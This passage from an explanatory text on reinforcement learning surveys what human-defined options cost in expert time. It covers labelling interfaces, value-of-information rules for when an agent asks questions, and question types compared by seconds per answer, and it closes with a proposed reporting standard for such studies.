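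*Learning Options through Human Interaction* (2011) timed the teaching of options, which took up to 20 minutes each. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) is a good model for current work. Its 26-person study measured the total time each person needed to give ten successful demonstrations and also counted failed attempts, neither of which can be seen from the number of successful demonstrations alone.

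The cost of a label also depends on the tool. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gave people a fixed time to compare videos of simulated robots. They made 86.7% more comparisons with an interface that showed many videos at once, cutting the time per comparison by almost half, though the sample was too small to establish statistical significance. Each session had seven three-minute rounds of feedback, and after each round people waited about two minutes while the models retrained. An employer would therefore have to pay for about 35 minutes to get 21 minutes of work.

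More labels don't always bring a proportional improvement. In *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026), agents learned options by imitation to make a wooden pickaxe in Craftax, a game similar to Minecraft. With 50 labelled episodes, every version failed completely, even with the correct skills. With 250, one hierarchical agent averaged a reward of 0.94 out of 1, and with 300 to 500 the hierarchical agents were close to perfect. A designer who can afford only 50 episodes of labels might do better to spend the money elsewhere.

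### Choosing the next question

An agent can reduce expert cost by asking only questions that are worth the expert's time. *Value of Information* (2026), a framework for deciding when an AI agent should question its user, gives the basic rule:

net value of a question = expected value of acting after the answer − value of acting now − cost of the question

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the agent asks the question with the highest net value after subtracting the effort of both asking and answering. If no question has a positive net value, it acts without asking. Counting the effort of answering matters for options because "What should I do next?" is as easy to ask as "Is this the right subgoal?" but harder to answer.

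Suppose the parcel robot is 60% sure that it should choose "take parcel" next. A right choice is worth 10 and a wrong one nothing, so acting now has an expected value of 6. A reliable answer from the expert would raise this to 10, a gain of 4. If we value the expert's time at 1, the robot should ask. Once the robot is 95% sure, an answer would add only 0.5, so the robot should stop asking.

This calculation covers one decision, but an answer can also help in later episodes. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore plans a robot's questions over a whole series of tasks. The robot sorts objects alongside a person. For each object, it can ask the person to teach it a skill, state a preference or do the job. One test set the cost of a lesson at 100 units, a stated preference at 20, a job the person does at 80 and a job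 the robot does at 10.

The break-even rule also applies to each skill separately. If a kind of object appears only once, teaching the robot costs 100 + 20 + 10 = 130, so the person should handle it for 80. If it appears twice, teaching costs 140, which is less than the 160 for doing both jobs by hand. If a lesson cost 200 units, the object would have to appear at least four times for teaching to cost less.

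On a real conveyor belt, the method's total cost averaged 870 units over four runs, compared with 1,075 for an earlier method that took future tasks into account but not the value of learning a preference. The earlier method asked for 14 preferences per run and the new one for 1.5. Many of the 14 were for objects that the earlier method then left to the person. In a fifth run, the robot could not learn to pick up a shiny white mug. The earlier method kept asking for lessons, while the new one lowered its estimate of how likely teaching was to succeed and left the mugs to the person. However, Vats and colleagues chose the unit costs themselves, and the robot has to know in advance which tasks are coming.

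Asking fewer questions does not always save time. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues compared three kinds of question for teaching a program to tell positive words from negative ones:

| Question | Seconds per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one word out of four and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

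Ranking needs the fewest answers, but picking takes slightly less time. The method therefore chooses the question expected to give the most information per second. The response times came from people, but the answers came from simulated annotators. Picking the best of four subgoals could likewise be more efficient than approving them one by one, but someone would have to time both to find out.

Asking for labels where the agent is most uncertain can also go wrong. In *Active Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Niu and Gu, 2020), five people guided a simulated four-legged robot through mazes by clicking on subgoals. One version started episodes where several copies of the high-level policy disagreed most. It needed more demonstrations than plain DAgger and succeeded less often, and the participants found it more physically demanding. The version that worked best discarded some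 of the last few labels after a failed episode, and did not select where to ask for labels. It needed the fewest demonstrations to reach success rates above 50%, though plain DAgger needed fewer to reach lower rates. Five people are too few to settle the matter, but disagreement between policies shows only that a label would be informative. The robot may rarely visit that state, in which case the label has little value.

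### A minimum reporting standard

A study of human-specified options should report at least:

1. the hours people spent on each line of the ledger, including abandoned designs, and how experienced those people were;
2. the number of designs they tried and the training runs they used to test them;
3. everything the agent received ready-made, such as detectors, controllers, demonstrations and the ability to reset the simulator to any state;
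4. the number of labels, inspections and interventions, the minutes they took, including waiting and failed attempts, and whether a person or a program provided them;
5. the time spent on repairs after the first full training run;
6. the hours spent tuning the flat agent used for comparison;
7. the price of an episode, and how many episodes the options must save to pay for themselves.

The sixth item keeps the comparison fair. If the designers spent 40 hours on options and two on the flat agent, some of the difference in results may come from the extra 38 hours of attention.

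A work diary would supply most of these figures. For the parcel robot, it might show six hours on three designs (two of them abandoned), five on detectors, four on inspections and five on repairs. At $60 an hour, those 20 hours cost $1,200. If each attempt by the robot costs 50 cents, the options save money overall once they spare the robot more than 2,400 attempts.
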